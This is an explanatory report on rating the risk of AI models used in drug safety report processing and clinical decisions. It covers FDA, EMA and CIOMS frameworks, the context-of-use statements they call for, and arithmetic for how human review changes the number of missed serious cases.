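# Context of use, AI autonomy and human oversight in clinical and drug safety decisions

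## Where AI models sit in clinical and drug safety decisions

An AI model's context of use is its specific role in answering a stated question, including what other information people use together with its output. A program that sorts reports of side effects does little harm while a trained person reads every report anyway. If the department stops reading the reports that the program marks as minor, a report of a dangerous side effect can go unread for months, even though the program hasn't changed. Hospitals, drug companies and regulators therefore need to know how a model's risk changes with its role, the human review of its output and its operating conditions.

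The question of where AI models sit in decisions comes up in both patient care and pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm. Modern pharmacovigilance took shape after the thalidomide disaster of the late 1950s and early 1960s, when a sedative caused severe birth defects. In 1968 the World Health Organization started a programme through which countries share reports of suspected harm. The number of reports now strains the people who read them. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) convened regulators, companies and academics to study how AI could help. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) describes growing report volumes and stricter rules as pressures toward automation. The project's web page, CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*, warns that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could eliminate the value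 that people add.

### From one report to a warning

Suppose a pharmacist learns that a patient on a new blood pressure medicine fainted and spent two nights in hospital, and writes to the manufacturer about it. The message becomes an individual case safety report, which describes a suspected harmful effect of a medicine in one patient. Nobody knows yet whether the medicine caused the faint.

Staff at the company check that the report includes the patient, reporter, suspected medicine and event needed to make it usable. They look for duplicates, since the hospital doctor may have also reported the same faint. They code the medicine and the event in standard vocabularies so that a later search finds every faint, whatever words the reporters used.

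Then they rate seriousness. In this field, an event is serious if it leads to death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect or something of comparable medical importance. A splitting headache can be severe without being serious. The rating has legal weight because seriousness is one of the usual grounds for requiring a company to submit a report, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The current international standard leaves those requirements to regional and local rules. Europe adopted the standard in the European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it as *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026).

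Finally, a medical reviewer assesses whether the medicine caused the faint. The reviewer considers whether it followed the first dose, whether the patient fainted again on restarting the medicine, and whether there is another explanation, such as dehydration. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?*, describe this as expert clinical judgement that nobody has yet turned into explicit steps for a computer. They argue that completeness checks and duplicate searches are much better suited to automation. Departments do not all work in the same order, and many sort reports by urgency as they arrive.

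A single report of fainting rarely shows whether a medicine was the cause, so reviewers also look for patterns across reports. They are looking for a safety signal, which EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines as information that suggests a new, possibly causal link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that is judged likely enough to justify checking. In the European Union, a company, a national authority or EMA validates the signal by checking that the evidence justifies further analysis. A designated country or expert then has 30 days to decide whether the signal should go to EMA's safety committee. The committee weighs all the available evidence and recommends what to do. The European Commission or a national authority then makes the decision, as EMA's slides on *GVP Module IX* show. The result may be a new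 warning in the product information, a restriction on who may take the medicine, or its withdrawal from the market. There may also be no action if the committee cannot establish a causal link.

Mistakes in the early steps affect the later ones, some more seriously than others. When reviewers validate a signal, they count cases after removing duplicates and consider how serious the reactions were. A missed duplicate slightly inflates the count, which CIOMS expects to have limited or no consequences for patients if the database is very large. Late detection of a grave harm from a medicine that millions of people take is rare but could be a public health disaster.

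A flag on a case means only that a person should look at that one report, while a safety signal concerns a medicine and a harm. Thousands of flagged reports may yield no signal if they all describe a well-known side effect, and a signal can come from a published study without any flagged report. Saying that software "detects signals" blurs this difference. Since the late 1990s, safety organisations have run statistical programs over their databases to find medicines and events that appear together more often than expected. The programs produce a list of pairs for specialists to examine, and a pair becomes a signal in EMA's sense only once somebody has judged that it deserves checking.

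### From a test to a treatment

The chain in patient care is shorter and more familiar. A clinician orders a test or opens a record, someone reads the result, a clinician diagnoses the patient, and treatment starts, changes or stops.

Hydroxychloroquine, a medicine for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, can damage the retina after years of use. An eye specialist examines the retina with a scan or an electrical test and reads the result for early damage. If there is any, the specialist and the prescribing doctor discuss whether to stop the medicine. CIOMS lists early detection of this damage among the clinical uses of AI that people are testing or have deployed, along with detecting poisoning by the heart medicine digoxin. The clinical finding can also lead to drug safety work, because the specialist may report the damage, and a safety department then processes it as a new individual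 case safety report.

Mistakes have different consequences in clinical and drug safety decisions. If a specialist overlooks damage from a medicine, the error affects that patient immediately, because they keep taking it. If a safety department misjudges one report, the patient it describes is probably unaffected, because their injury has already happened. The error harms later patients only if it delays a safety signal. A clinician checking a model's output can also usually examine the patient again or order another test, while a safety reviewer has a written account and perhaps a reply to a follow-up letter.

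### What a model can do in either chain

CIOMS describes the division of work between people and AI as a continuum, from a system that prepares material for a human assessor to a nearly automatic one where people check only a sample of the output. We distinguish six positions along this continuum.

| Role of the model | Example in drug safety | Example in patient care | What a person still does |
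|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing material | Pulls dates, doses and symptoms out of a report's free text | Summarises a long record before a consultation | Makes the decision, partly from the prepared material |
| Ranking a queue | Puts probably urgent reports first | Puts scans with possible bleeding first | Reads every case, in a different order |
| Flagging cases | Selects reports for medical review | Selects scans for a specialist | Reads the selected cases |
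| Recommending | Proposes a seriousness rating | Proposes a diagnosis | Accepts or rejects each proposal |
| Deciding with a veto | Rating takes effect unless a reviewer objects within a day | Follow-up scan goes ahead unless the doctor cancels it | Can stop any single decision |
| Deciding alone | Rating takes effect at once | Patient receives a "normal" result directly | Watches overall performance |

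Several of these are in routine use. CIOMS lists automatic coding of medicines and duplicate detection in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of reports, as well as duplicate detection at the FDA and automated triage of individual reports at the Swedish medicines agency.

The roles in the table run only roughly from safest to most dangerous. Wu and colleagues point out that a large language model (a general-purpose text model) can leave out key information even when it only summarizes a report, and a reviewer who works from the summary has no way of noticing the gap. Ranking is harmless as long as the staff get through the whole queue. The value of a veto depends on how much time and information the person holding it has.

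Flagging needs the most care because it includes an automatic decision that is easy to overlook. When a model selects cases for a person to read, it also excludes the rest. Unless someone reads those too, each exclusion is an unreviewed classification, meaning a model output that takes effect without a person checking the case.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three terms for human oversight recur in guidance and law. They come from *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that the European Commission set up.

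- Human-in-the-loop: a person can intervene in every decision the system makes.
- Human-on-the-loop: a person takes part in the design and monitors operation, but does not check each decision.
- Human-in-command: people decide whether, when and how to use the system at all, and can override it.

One system can involve all three forms of human oversight. In an example from CIOMS, managers first decide to build a system for a safety task (human-in-command). Specialists help define its context of use and its test data, and later run quality checks on it (human-on-the-loop). If the system is only partly automated and a person takes part in each run, that is human-in-the-loop.

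Organisations use these terms differently enough to mislead readers. In the summary of the same work, CIOMS describes human-on-the-loop as an arrangement in which the machine decides by itself "or otherwise returns a result that is checked by a human". A reader who knows the Commission's terms would probably call the second case human-in-the-loop. That term has a broader meaning in machine learning. *Human In The Loop*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, also applies it to people who label training data or evaluate a model, who may never see a live case. A supplier's assurance that there is "a human in the loop" therefore does not specify who looks at what, or when.

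Even in the Commission's sense, the phrase means only that a person can intervene. People tend to accept a machine's output (automation bias), so whether the person does intervene when the model is wrong should be tested.

### Right and wrong answers

Take 100 incoming reports, of which 20 describe serious events and 80 do not. A seriousness classifier, a model that labels each report serious or non-serious, gives these results:

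| | Labelled serious | Labelled non-serious |
|---|---|---|
| 20 serious reports | 18 | 2 missed cases |
| 80 non-serious reports | 12 false alarms | 68 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model identifies, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out, here 68 of 80, or 85%. The 2 missed cases are false negatives, and the 12 false alarms are false positives. The same measures apply to a human reviewer.

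Accuracy alone doesn't measure how many serious reports the classifier misses. The classifier labels about 86 reports in 100 correctly, but a program that labelled every report non-serious would get about 80 right and miss all the serious ones.

Improving one of the two measures also tends to worsen the other. Many classifiers produce a score, and people choose the threshold above which a report counts as serious. A lower threshold might catch the two missed cases but cause more false alarms. Which error is more acceptable depends on what happens to a report after the model labels it.

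Both measures assume that the right answer is known. That is mostly reasonable for seriousness, because the criteria are fairly definite. It is much less reasonable for cause. Wu and colleagues cite full agreement among human assessors in only about 61% of cases, even with only two categories to choose from. Some of what looks like model error on that task is therefore disagreement among experts.

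### One classifier in two roles

Now put the seriousness classifier to work in a company's safety department.

In the first role, the model flags reports it labels serious, and these go to the top of a specialist's list. The specialist still rates every report, flagged or not, before any rating counts. A false alarm takes a few minutes to read. If the model misses a serious case, the specialist still reads it, but later than they should, possibly after a legal deadline.

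In the second role, the model's classification takes effect without human review. Reports it labels serious go straight to the regulator, which then has to deal with the 12 false alarms. The other reports enter the database as non-serious, including the two missed cases. A statistical search may still count those two, but no one is scheduled to read them, and their label gives no reason to.

Many departments will prefer a middle option, in which the specialist reads only the flagged reports. This saves most of the reading and keeps a person in the process who can correct false alarms. The two missed cases are still missed, as they are under full automation, because the specialist never sees them. When a seriousness classifier turns out to be missing cases, CIOMS's remedy is for people to review every report labelled *non-serious*, which is where the missed cases are, until they have understood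 the fault and dealt with it.

The model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in all these arrangements, but its output gets a different weight relative to other evidence. The FDA calls this weight model influence and combines it with the seriousness of a wrong decision to rate the model's risk.

Risk can also shift with the operating conditions, which are the inputs, population, threshold, staffing, time limits and fallback under which an organisation allows a model to run. Reports may start to arrive in a language that was rare in the training data, or a manager may raise the threshold to shorten the list. The specialist may also go on leave in a busy month, and a stand-in may get through only the top half of the queue before the deadline. The missed cases near the bottom then go unread, just as they would in the second role, even though neither the model nor the written procedure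 has changed.

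## Defining the context of use and rating the risk

Before a safety department can rate the risk of its seriousness classifier, somebody has to write down what the classifier is for. One method comes from FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The method has seven steps:

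1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible in that context of use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

The FDA based the concepts in steps 1 to 3 on ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for judging computer models of medical devices. Engineers developed it for physics-based models, such as a simulation of the stress on a hip implant. That simulation needs more checking if it replaces a laboratory test than if it only helps engineers choose which test to run.

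The guidance is still a draft, and it wouldn't be binding even in final form. The FDA's website marked it "Not for implementation" in late June 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on the guidance, told the trade publication PharmaVoice in July that she expected no change in the agency's policy on companies' use of AI. Under an executive order, however, the agency now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

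The guidance covers drug safety work. The FDA counts what companies do to comply with its rules as regulatory decision-making, and it lists the processing of side-effect reports among its examples of AI use. The guidance excludes drug discovery and internal efficiency tools that do not affect patient safety, drug quality or study results. The boundary can be unclear, as with a program that sorts reports by urgency, which looks like an efficiency tool but affects safety if the reports at the bottom go unread. Eglovitch (2025), in *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*, reports that Fakhouri sees similar grey areas in clinical trials and manufacturing, where FDA inspectors can examine a model even if it never appears in a submission.

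A hospital's diagnostic software may count as a medical device, for which the FDA has separate guidance. The first three steps are still useful for such software because they come from a device standard.

### Stating the question

The question of interest is the specific decision or concern that the model helps to settle. The FDA explains it with two invented drugs.

Drug A is in development and can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours of monitoring after the dose. Some turned out to be at low risk, so in its next trial the company wants to use a model to identify which participants are at low risk and don't need to stay.

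Drug B is an injectable medicine in vials that hold several doses. The manufacturer wants an AI system to check images of every vial for the right fill level. The question is whether the vials meet the fill volume specification.

Neither question mentions a model. Staff could answer the first by examining participants and the second by measuring vials. The seriousness of a wrong decision depends on the question, so a company can make its model look safer by asking a narrower one. Suppose the Drug A team wrote that the model helps to decide "which participants' files a physician should read first". A wrong answer to that sounds like a minor inconvenience, even though the process still ends in a decision about whether each participant goes home or stays. The team should state that final decision in its question.

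The same applies to the seriousness classifier. The question is whether a report describes an event that meets at least one seriousness criterion. Putting some reports at the top of a list is one way to use the model to help answer that question, so it belongs in the context of use.

### Describing the role and the other evidence

The FDA wants the context of use to describe in detail what the company will model and how it will use the output. The company should also state whether it will use other information alongside the output to answer the question.

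Drug A's model predicts each participant's risk from laboratory values and other characteristics recorded at the start of the trial. It sorts participants into low-risk and high-risk groups, and this grouping alone determines who goes home. Drug B's model checks the images for deviations in volume. Before the manufacturer releases a batch, staff also measure the fill volume in a representative sample of vials, independently of the model.

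### Combining influence and consequence

The FDA then rates model influence and decision consequence separately. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm that could follow from a wrong answer, and the FDA recommends considering both how severe and how probable that harm is. Model risk combines the two ratings and rises with either.

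| | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | High, because only the model determines who goes home | High, because a participant could have a life-threatening reaction away from proper treatment | High |
| Drug B | Low, because staff test a sample from each batch | High, because a wrong volume can lead to medication errors | Medium |

Model risk here means the possibility that the model's output will contribute to a wrong decision and so to harm, not a property of the software itself.

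The rating determines how much work comes next. For some low-risk models, the FDA may request only minimal information about the design, data and testing. For a high-risk model, it may request everything on its list and more, and expects stricter performance criteria. The Drug A team would have to explain where its training data came from, how it kept the test data separate and how uncertain the predictions are.

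Drug B's low influence rating is open to argument. Sampling is good at catching faults that affect a whole batch, such as those caused by a badly adjusted filling machine, because almost any sample will show them, but it often misses rare faults. If 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and staff measure 50, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 10 is about 5%. The model is the only check on the other 9,950 vials. The low rating is reasonable if the decision is whether to release the batch, but much less so if the concern is a single underfilled vial reaching a patient.

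### Why review lowers only the influence

The FDA wants companies to judge decision consequence regardless of whether or how they use a model. Sending home a participant who needed monitoring is equally dangerous whether a model or a physician made the mistake. A human reviewer can make that mistake less likely by bringing other evidence to the decision, which lowers the rating for model influence but not for decision consequence.

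Without this rule, a company could count the same physician's review twice, arguing first that the model has little influence because a physician checks its output, and then that a wrong output has little consequence because the physician would catch it. Both ratings would then be modest even though a life-threatening reaction was at stake.

The rule also keeps the risk at medium or above when the consequence is high. Drug B has high consequence and low influence, and its risk is still medium. By the same reasoning, no amount of review would bring Drug A's risk below medium while a wrong discharge can kill someone.

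A company can lower the consequence of a wrong decision by changing what happens after it. If Drug A's participants had an alarm at home and a nurse a few minutes away, a reaction there might be much less dangerous. This change in care would protect participants no matter who misjudged the risk.

The FDA lists several remedies for a model that has too little evidence to support its level of risk. The company can lower the model's influence by bringing in other evidence. It can also test the model more rigorously, train it on more data, introduce controls or try a different modelling approach. If none of these is enough, the company has to revise the context of use or give it up.

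### Adding a physician to Drug A

Now suppose a physician has to approve each "low risk" label before the participant goes home. On paper, the model's output is no longer the only basis for sending someone home, but whether its influence has fallen depends on what the physician adds to the decision.

A physician who sees the label and the same baseline values that went into the model has little basis for questioning the label. They may spot a mistyped laboratory result or know something about the participant's history, but otherwise they can only guess whether the model weighted the values properly. An examination a few hours after the dose is much more useful because it could reveal early signs of the reaction, which measurements taken before the dose could not show.

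The physician also needs time and the authority to refuse. If 40 participants are waiting to leave at five o'clock, and keeping one of them means finding a bed and explaining the cost to the company, approval will probably become a formality. Recording a judgement before seeing the label helps the physician resist automation bias.

The physician needs to review the "low risk" labels, because a false "low risk" is the dangerous error. Checking only the "high risk" labels could free some beds by sending people home, but would catch none of the participants whom the model had wrongly released.

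The company can test this before the trial begins, using records from the earlier trials, in which everyone stayed in hospital and staff saw who had the reaction. It could give physicians a set of these records, label some of the participants who went on to react as "low risk", and count how many of those participants the physicians would have kept in hospital. If the physicians would have sent most of them home, the model's influence is still high, whatever the written procedure. The FDA similarly recommends that companies evaluate the performance of the person and the model together for any context of use with a human in the loop.

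The model's influence would be lower still if the physician assessed each participant without seeing the model's output, and participants went home only if both assessments were low risk. A false "low risk" from the model would then do harm only if the physician made the same mistake. That may still happen, because a participant who looks healthy on every measurement is hard for either to classify correctly. This arrangement would also keep more people in hospital, which gives up part of what the company wanted from the model.

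### Two statements for one classifier

The statements below are for an imaginary company that uses the seriousness classifier in two ways. The classifier gives each report a score between 0 and 1, and the question of interest is the same in both columns. The numbers are illustrative, and a real company would have to justify each one with test results.

| | Flagging model | Unreviewed classification |
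|---|---|---|
| Role | Flags probably serious reports and moves them to the top of a specialist's list. The specialist rates every report. | Labels each report serious or non-serious. The label becomes the company's rating at once. |
| Inputs | The reporter's written account, coded event terms, the patient's age and the reported outcome | The same |
| Population | Reports in English about medicines that the company has sold for at least five years | The same |
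| Threshold | Flags a report at a score of 0.5 or more | Labels a report serious at a score of 0.2 or more |
| Reviewer | A safety specialist trained in the seriousness criteria reads flagged reports on the day they arrive and all others within three working days. | Nobody reads the report before the label takes effect. Each week a specialist reads 50 randomly chosen reports labelled non-serious. |
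| Other evidence | The full original report with attachments, and replies to follow-up questions | None for the individual report |
| Exclusions | Clinical trial reports, which another team handles | Clinical trial reports, as well as any report that mentions a death, a pregnancy or a child, has an attachment or lacks an outcome. Apart from the trial reports, a specialist rates all of these. |
| Fallback | If the model is unavailable, specialists read reports in order of arrival. If any report waits longer than three working days, a trained deputy joins them. | If the model is unavailable, specialists rate all new reports. They do the same if a weekly check finds two or more missed serious cases, and they also reread every report labelled non-serious since the last satisfactory check. |

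The unreviewed classifier has the lower threshold because no specialist is due to read most of the serious cases it misses. The company accepts that it will therefore send the regulator more false alarms.

The FDA gives no worked example from drug safety, so the ratings are a matter of judgement. The question, the medicines and the decision consequence are the same in both columns. Medium seems a reasonable rating for the consequence. A wrong rating could make the company miss a legal deadline or delay a safety signal, but a single report matters less for a medicine that people have taken for years than for a new one. The flagging model has low influence because a specialist reads the whole report and makes the rating. The unreviewed classifier has high influence because no other evidence contributes to the decision. That would put the flagging model at low to medium risk and the unreviewed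 classifier at medium to high.

The company's weekly sample does not lower the classifier's influence as the sample of vials does for Drug B, because the safety specialist reads the 50 reports after their labels have taken effect, when some deadlines may already have passed. Staff measure Drug B's vials before release, and a bad result can stop the whole batch. The weekly check is a good way to notice that the classifier is getting worse, but it adds no evidence to any rating at the time the company makes it.

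### How statements go wrong

A vague role is the easiest failure to recognise. "The model supports case processing" could describe either column of the table, and so could the more precise-sounding "assists reviewers in assessing seriousness". A useful test is whether someone outside the department could tell from the statement what happens to a report with a score of 0.4. In the flagging column, the report stays unflagged and a specialist reads it within three working days, while in the other column it gets the label "serious" and goes to the regulator.

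Phrases such as "with human oversight" and "subject to medical review" give no more information about the reviewer than "a human in the loop" does. In the unreviewed column, a specialist still reviews some reports each week, so a supplier could truthfully describe that system as subject to human review. A company that relied on such a phrase to rate its model's influence would rate it too low.

The hardest failure to spot occurs when a context-of-use statement is accurate at first but daily use later departs from it. If a short-staffed department stops reading unflagged reports, for example, the flagging model's influence on those reports becomes as high as in the unreviewed column. But the company chose the model's threshold and exclusions on the assumption that a specialist would read every report.

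A model's use can also drift for reasons other than a staff shortage. A team searching the database for safety signals might filter out reports labelled non-serious, although the company tested the label only for ordering a queue. In patient care, the Drug A team might apply its model to a higher dose, or to people with kidney disease, whom the earlier trials had excluded. Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025), a law firm's summary, warns that a change in how a model is used may require a company to repeat the assessment, just as a change in the model may.

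Records of what staff actually do are the best protection against drift. In the flagging example, the department can measure the share of unflagged reports that a specialist opens within three working days. If that share falls from nearly all to 60%, the context-of-use statement no longer describes the system, and the risk rating based on it is out of date.

### Other rating schemes

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) sets out two categories of concern for uses of AI in its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024). A use has "high patient risk" if it affects patient safety and "high regulatory impact" if it substantially affects regulatory decisions, as the law firm Bird & Bird summarises in *EMA's finalised reflection paper on the use of AI*. The draft used the single term "high risk". EMA replaced it after the European Union's AI Act gave that term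 a legal definition, according to RAPS's *EMA adopts reflection paper on AI/ML*.

EMA would probably rate the Drug A model as high patient risk with or without the physician, since the model affects participants' safety either way. The physician's role would instead affect which safeguards EMA expects, because these should fit the AI's level of autonomy, as GaBI Online's *European position paper on AI in medicinal product lifecycle* explains. In the FDA's scheme, the physician could change the risk rating itself.

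The two agencies also differ in how they treat a model that analyses trial results for an approval application. Such a model may never be used in a patient's care, but it could have high regulatory impact. The FDA has no separate category for regulatory impact and would treat a mistaken approval as part of the decision consequence. The agencies have cooperated on ten principles for AI in drug development, which the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* dates to January 2026.

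The international guideline ICH M15 is much closer to the FDA's method. It covers model-informed drug development, in which companies use mathematical models to help answer questions such as which dose to give. EMA's committee adopted the final text in January 2026, according to the cover of EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), and the FDA has issued it as final US guidance. Its framework includes the question of interest, the context of use, model influence, the consequences of a wrong decision and model risk, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts M15 guideline*. It also adds model impact, roughly how far the evidence from the model departs from what regulators would normally expect. If a company offered a simulation in place of a separate dosing trial in children, the FDA's AI matrix would rate the simulation's influence and the consequence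 of a wrong dose, while an assessor using M15 would also consider that the trial is missing.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire for federal departments that want to automate administrative decisions. It would apply to Health Canada, the country's medicines regulator, but not to a drug company. The answers produce a score and one of four impact levels, which depend partly on how severe and how reversible the effects on people would be. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, so Health Canada could not let a model with such a rating decide by itself whether to suspend a medicine. In the FDA's method, human review is instead one of the facts that determine the rating. A high-risk rating there means that a company needs stronger evidence, but the FDA may still accept the model.

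### Disagreement over the ratings

All of these schemes depend on the judgement of the people who apply them. The FDA acknowledges this, and expects companies and its own staff to contribute expertise to assessing model risk. Its draft has no numerical cut-off between low and high influence. Two competent teams could easily disagree about Drug B, for example, if one was thinking of batches and the other of single vials.

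Critics have mostly asked regulators for firmer definitions and more examples. *Response public consultation EMA AI reflection paper* (2023), from Health Action International, which campaigns for access to medicines, urged EMA to define high-risk uses with concrete indicators. It also asked EMA to specify whether it meant risks to patient safety, to scientific rigour or to people's access to treatment. EMA's two categories partly answer the question about types of risk. They help less with the request for concrete indicators, because people can still disagree about when an effect on a regulatory decision is "substantial".

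Drug companies have made similar requests. *Europe's pharmaceutical industry wants more clarity on ICH's modeling guideline* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that European industry groups wanted more information and examples in the draft of M15. Anindita Saha, an FDA official, said at a conference in June 2026 that companies commenting on the AI guidance wanted "practical examples and practical use cases". The agency could draw examples from the more than 1,000 submissions with AI elements that its drug and biologics centres have received, but Saha said that some of the information is confidential (Eglovitch, 2026, *DIA*).

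Fakhouri defends the flexibility of the guidance but now sees a drawback. She told Trang (2026), in *A former AI regulator, now in industry*, that the FDA deliberately avoided prescribing exact steps. She is now an executive at Parexel, which runs trials for drug companies, and she finds that companies interpret the guidance as cautiously as possible because they fear inspections. She also thinks that some FDA divisions are more risk-averse than others even when the technology is no riskier, and she has encouraged the agency to publish more use cases. Parexel advises companies on these questions, so she has a commercial interest in how the FDA answers them, but her account fits what Saha heard from industry.

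None of this shows how often raters disagree. A company can easily check this for its own models by having two people separately rate the same context-of-use statement. If they differ on influence, the statement may be missing a fact, such as who reads the unflagged reports. They may also differ on consequence, possibly because they are answering different questions.

The Drug A team could also discuss its rating with the FDA before the trial, which the agency strongly encourages. Safety departments, by contrast, generally keep their procedures on file for inspectors instead of submitting them, and the FDA allows them to complete all seven steps without consulting it first. When it published the draft, the agency asked whether separate guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance would be helpful.

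## Calculating what human review changes

The number of errors a company's reviewers will prevent depends on which reports they read and whose answer counts when they disagree with the model. The company can't work out this number from a "low" rating of the model's influence, but it can estimate it with simple arithmetic.

In this illustrative example, a company receives 100,000 reports, of which 10,000 describe serious events. Its seriousness classifier has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it correctly flags 9,500 serious reports and wrongly flags 9,000 non-serious ones. It leaves 81,500 reports unflagged, and 500 of those are serious. The reviewers are more accurate than the classifier, recognising 98% of the serious reports they read and correctly rejecting 95% of the non-serious ones.

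| What people do | Reports read | Serious reports missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the model's label takes effect | 0 | 500 | 9,000 |
| Read only the flagged reports | 18,500 | 690 | 450 |
| Read everything, and either flag counts | 100,000 | 10 | 13,050 |
| Read everything, and only the person's rating counts | 100,000 | 200 | 4,500 |

When reviewers read only the flagged reports, they remove 8,550 false alarms. They also wrongly reject 190 serious reports that the model flagged correctly, and they never see the 500 serious reports that it did not flag.

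Suppose reviewers read every report. If a flag from either the model or the reviewer counts, a serious report is missed only when both fail to flag it, which happens to 2% of the 500 serious reports. However, reviewers can't overrule the model's 9,000 false alarms, and they add 4,050 of their own. If only the reviewer's rating counts, the model's flags only set the reading order, and the errors are the ones reviewers would make alone. Both results assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

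### The reports left unflagged

Even perfect reviewers would miss the 500 serious reports left unflagged if they read only the flagged ones. Safety therefore depends on what happens to the 81,500 unflagged reports, more than four-fifths of the total, which only the model has classified. If specialists also read these reports, they will find most of the 500 serious ones, but late. If the department reads a random sample of 1,000, it can expect to find about six serious reports, enough to help estimate how many were missed but only a small share of them. If it files the reports unread, the model's label is final.

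*AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays* (2022) shows the same trade-off on a small scale. Radiologists working alone had an average sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 76%. Automatically accepting the software's extra flags raised sensitivity to 80% and lowered specificity to 66%. When another radiologist accepted or rejected each flag, specificity rose back to 73% and sensitivity fell to 78%. The software had flagged only 42% of the cases that the first radiologists missed, so checking its flags could not help with the other 58%.

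The share of cases that no human reads can also be large in practice. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a January 2026 meta-analysis, describes mammography studies in which software cleared the scans it scored as very low risk, removing 20% to 70% of examinations from the radiologists' workload.

### Formulas for combined errors

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let S be the number of serious reports and N the number of non-serious ones, and let a be the model's sensitivity and b its specificity. The reviewer needs four numbers, because people may perform differently on flagged and unflagged reports:

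- k is the share of correctly flagged reports that the reviewer keeps.
- r is the share of false flags that the reviewer rejects.
- u is the share of unflagged serious reports that the reviewer finds.
- v is the share of unflagged non-serious reports that the reviewer leaves alone.

| What people do | Serious reports missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | S(1 − a) | N(1 − b) |
| Read only the flagged reports | S(1 − ak) | N(1 − b)(1 − r) |
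| Read everything, either flag counts | S(1 − a)(1 − u) | N(1 − bv) |
| Read everything, person's rating counts | S[a(1 − k) + (1 − a)(1 − u)] | N[(1 − b)(1 − r) + b(1 − v)] |

Independence means that u equals k and v equals r. The reviewer is then as likely to miss a serious report that the model missed as one that the model caught.

That is a strong assumption, because the model probably misses reports that are hard to judge, such as those with vague accounts of the event. Suppose the reviewer finds only half of the 500 serious reports that the model missed. If either flag counts, the company then misses 250 serious reports instead of 10. If only the reviewer's rating counts, it misses 440 instead of 200. Testing only reports the model flagged would not reveal the problem, because the reviewer still identifies 98% of the serious ones.

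Statisticians can express the overlap as a correlation. If the model misses a share m of serious reports and the reviewer misses a share h, the share that both miss is

mh + ρ√[m(1 − m)h(1 − h)]

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. In the example with 250 shared misses, m is 5% and h is 4.4%. Independence would predict 22 shared misses, and ρ is about 0.5.

### Why shared errors are likely

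Software engineers have encountered this problem too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment with 27 separately written versions of one program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Shared failures are expected when some inputs are harder for every version.

A clinician and a language model can also come to share errors when one sees the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which both proposed diagnoses. When the model answered second, it repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first.

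One proposal is that, before using a model, hospitals record clinicians' unaided diagnoses, run the model on the same cases and count how often both are wrong. In the proposal's hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the audit both are wrong in 1.5%.

Showing that errors *are* independent takes far more data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the independent rate. Because of sampling uncertainty, a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of those with 20,000. Few hospitals could check that many cases. Until a department has such data, it should treat the 10 missed reports in the example as a best case.

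People can also misjudge how much their evidence overlaps with an AI model's when they combine the two opinions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A positive result from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent positives raise it to 83%. If both relied on the same X-ray, their agreement would be much weaker evidence, but a doctor who overlooked this would still treat it as independent confirmation. In the paper's mathematical model, this double counting can make a doctor perform worse with AI advice than without it.

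### Putting costs on the errors

To choose between the arrangements, a company has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case. Suppose that reading a report takes six minutes, a false alarm wastes an hour, and the company would spend 20 hours to avoid missing one serious report, or 50 hours for a newer medicine. If each missed serious report is counted as that many hours, the total hours for each arrangement are as follows.

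| What people do | Missed case costs 20 hours | Missed case costs 50 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19,000 | 34,000 |
| Read only the flagged reports | 16,100 | 36,800 |
| Read everything, either flag counts, independent errors | 23,250 | 23,550 |
| The same, but reviewers find half of the model's misses | 28,050 | 35,550 |
| Read everything, person's rating counts, independent errors | 18,500 | 24,500 |
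| The same, but reviewers find half of the model's misses | 23,300 | 36,500 |

If each missed case counts as 20 hours, reading only the cases the model flags takes the fewest total hours. At 50 hours per missed case, reading every case gives a much lower total if the reviewers' errors are independent of the model's. If reviewers find only half of the cases the model missed, leaving the model unreviewed gives the lowest total, by a small margin.

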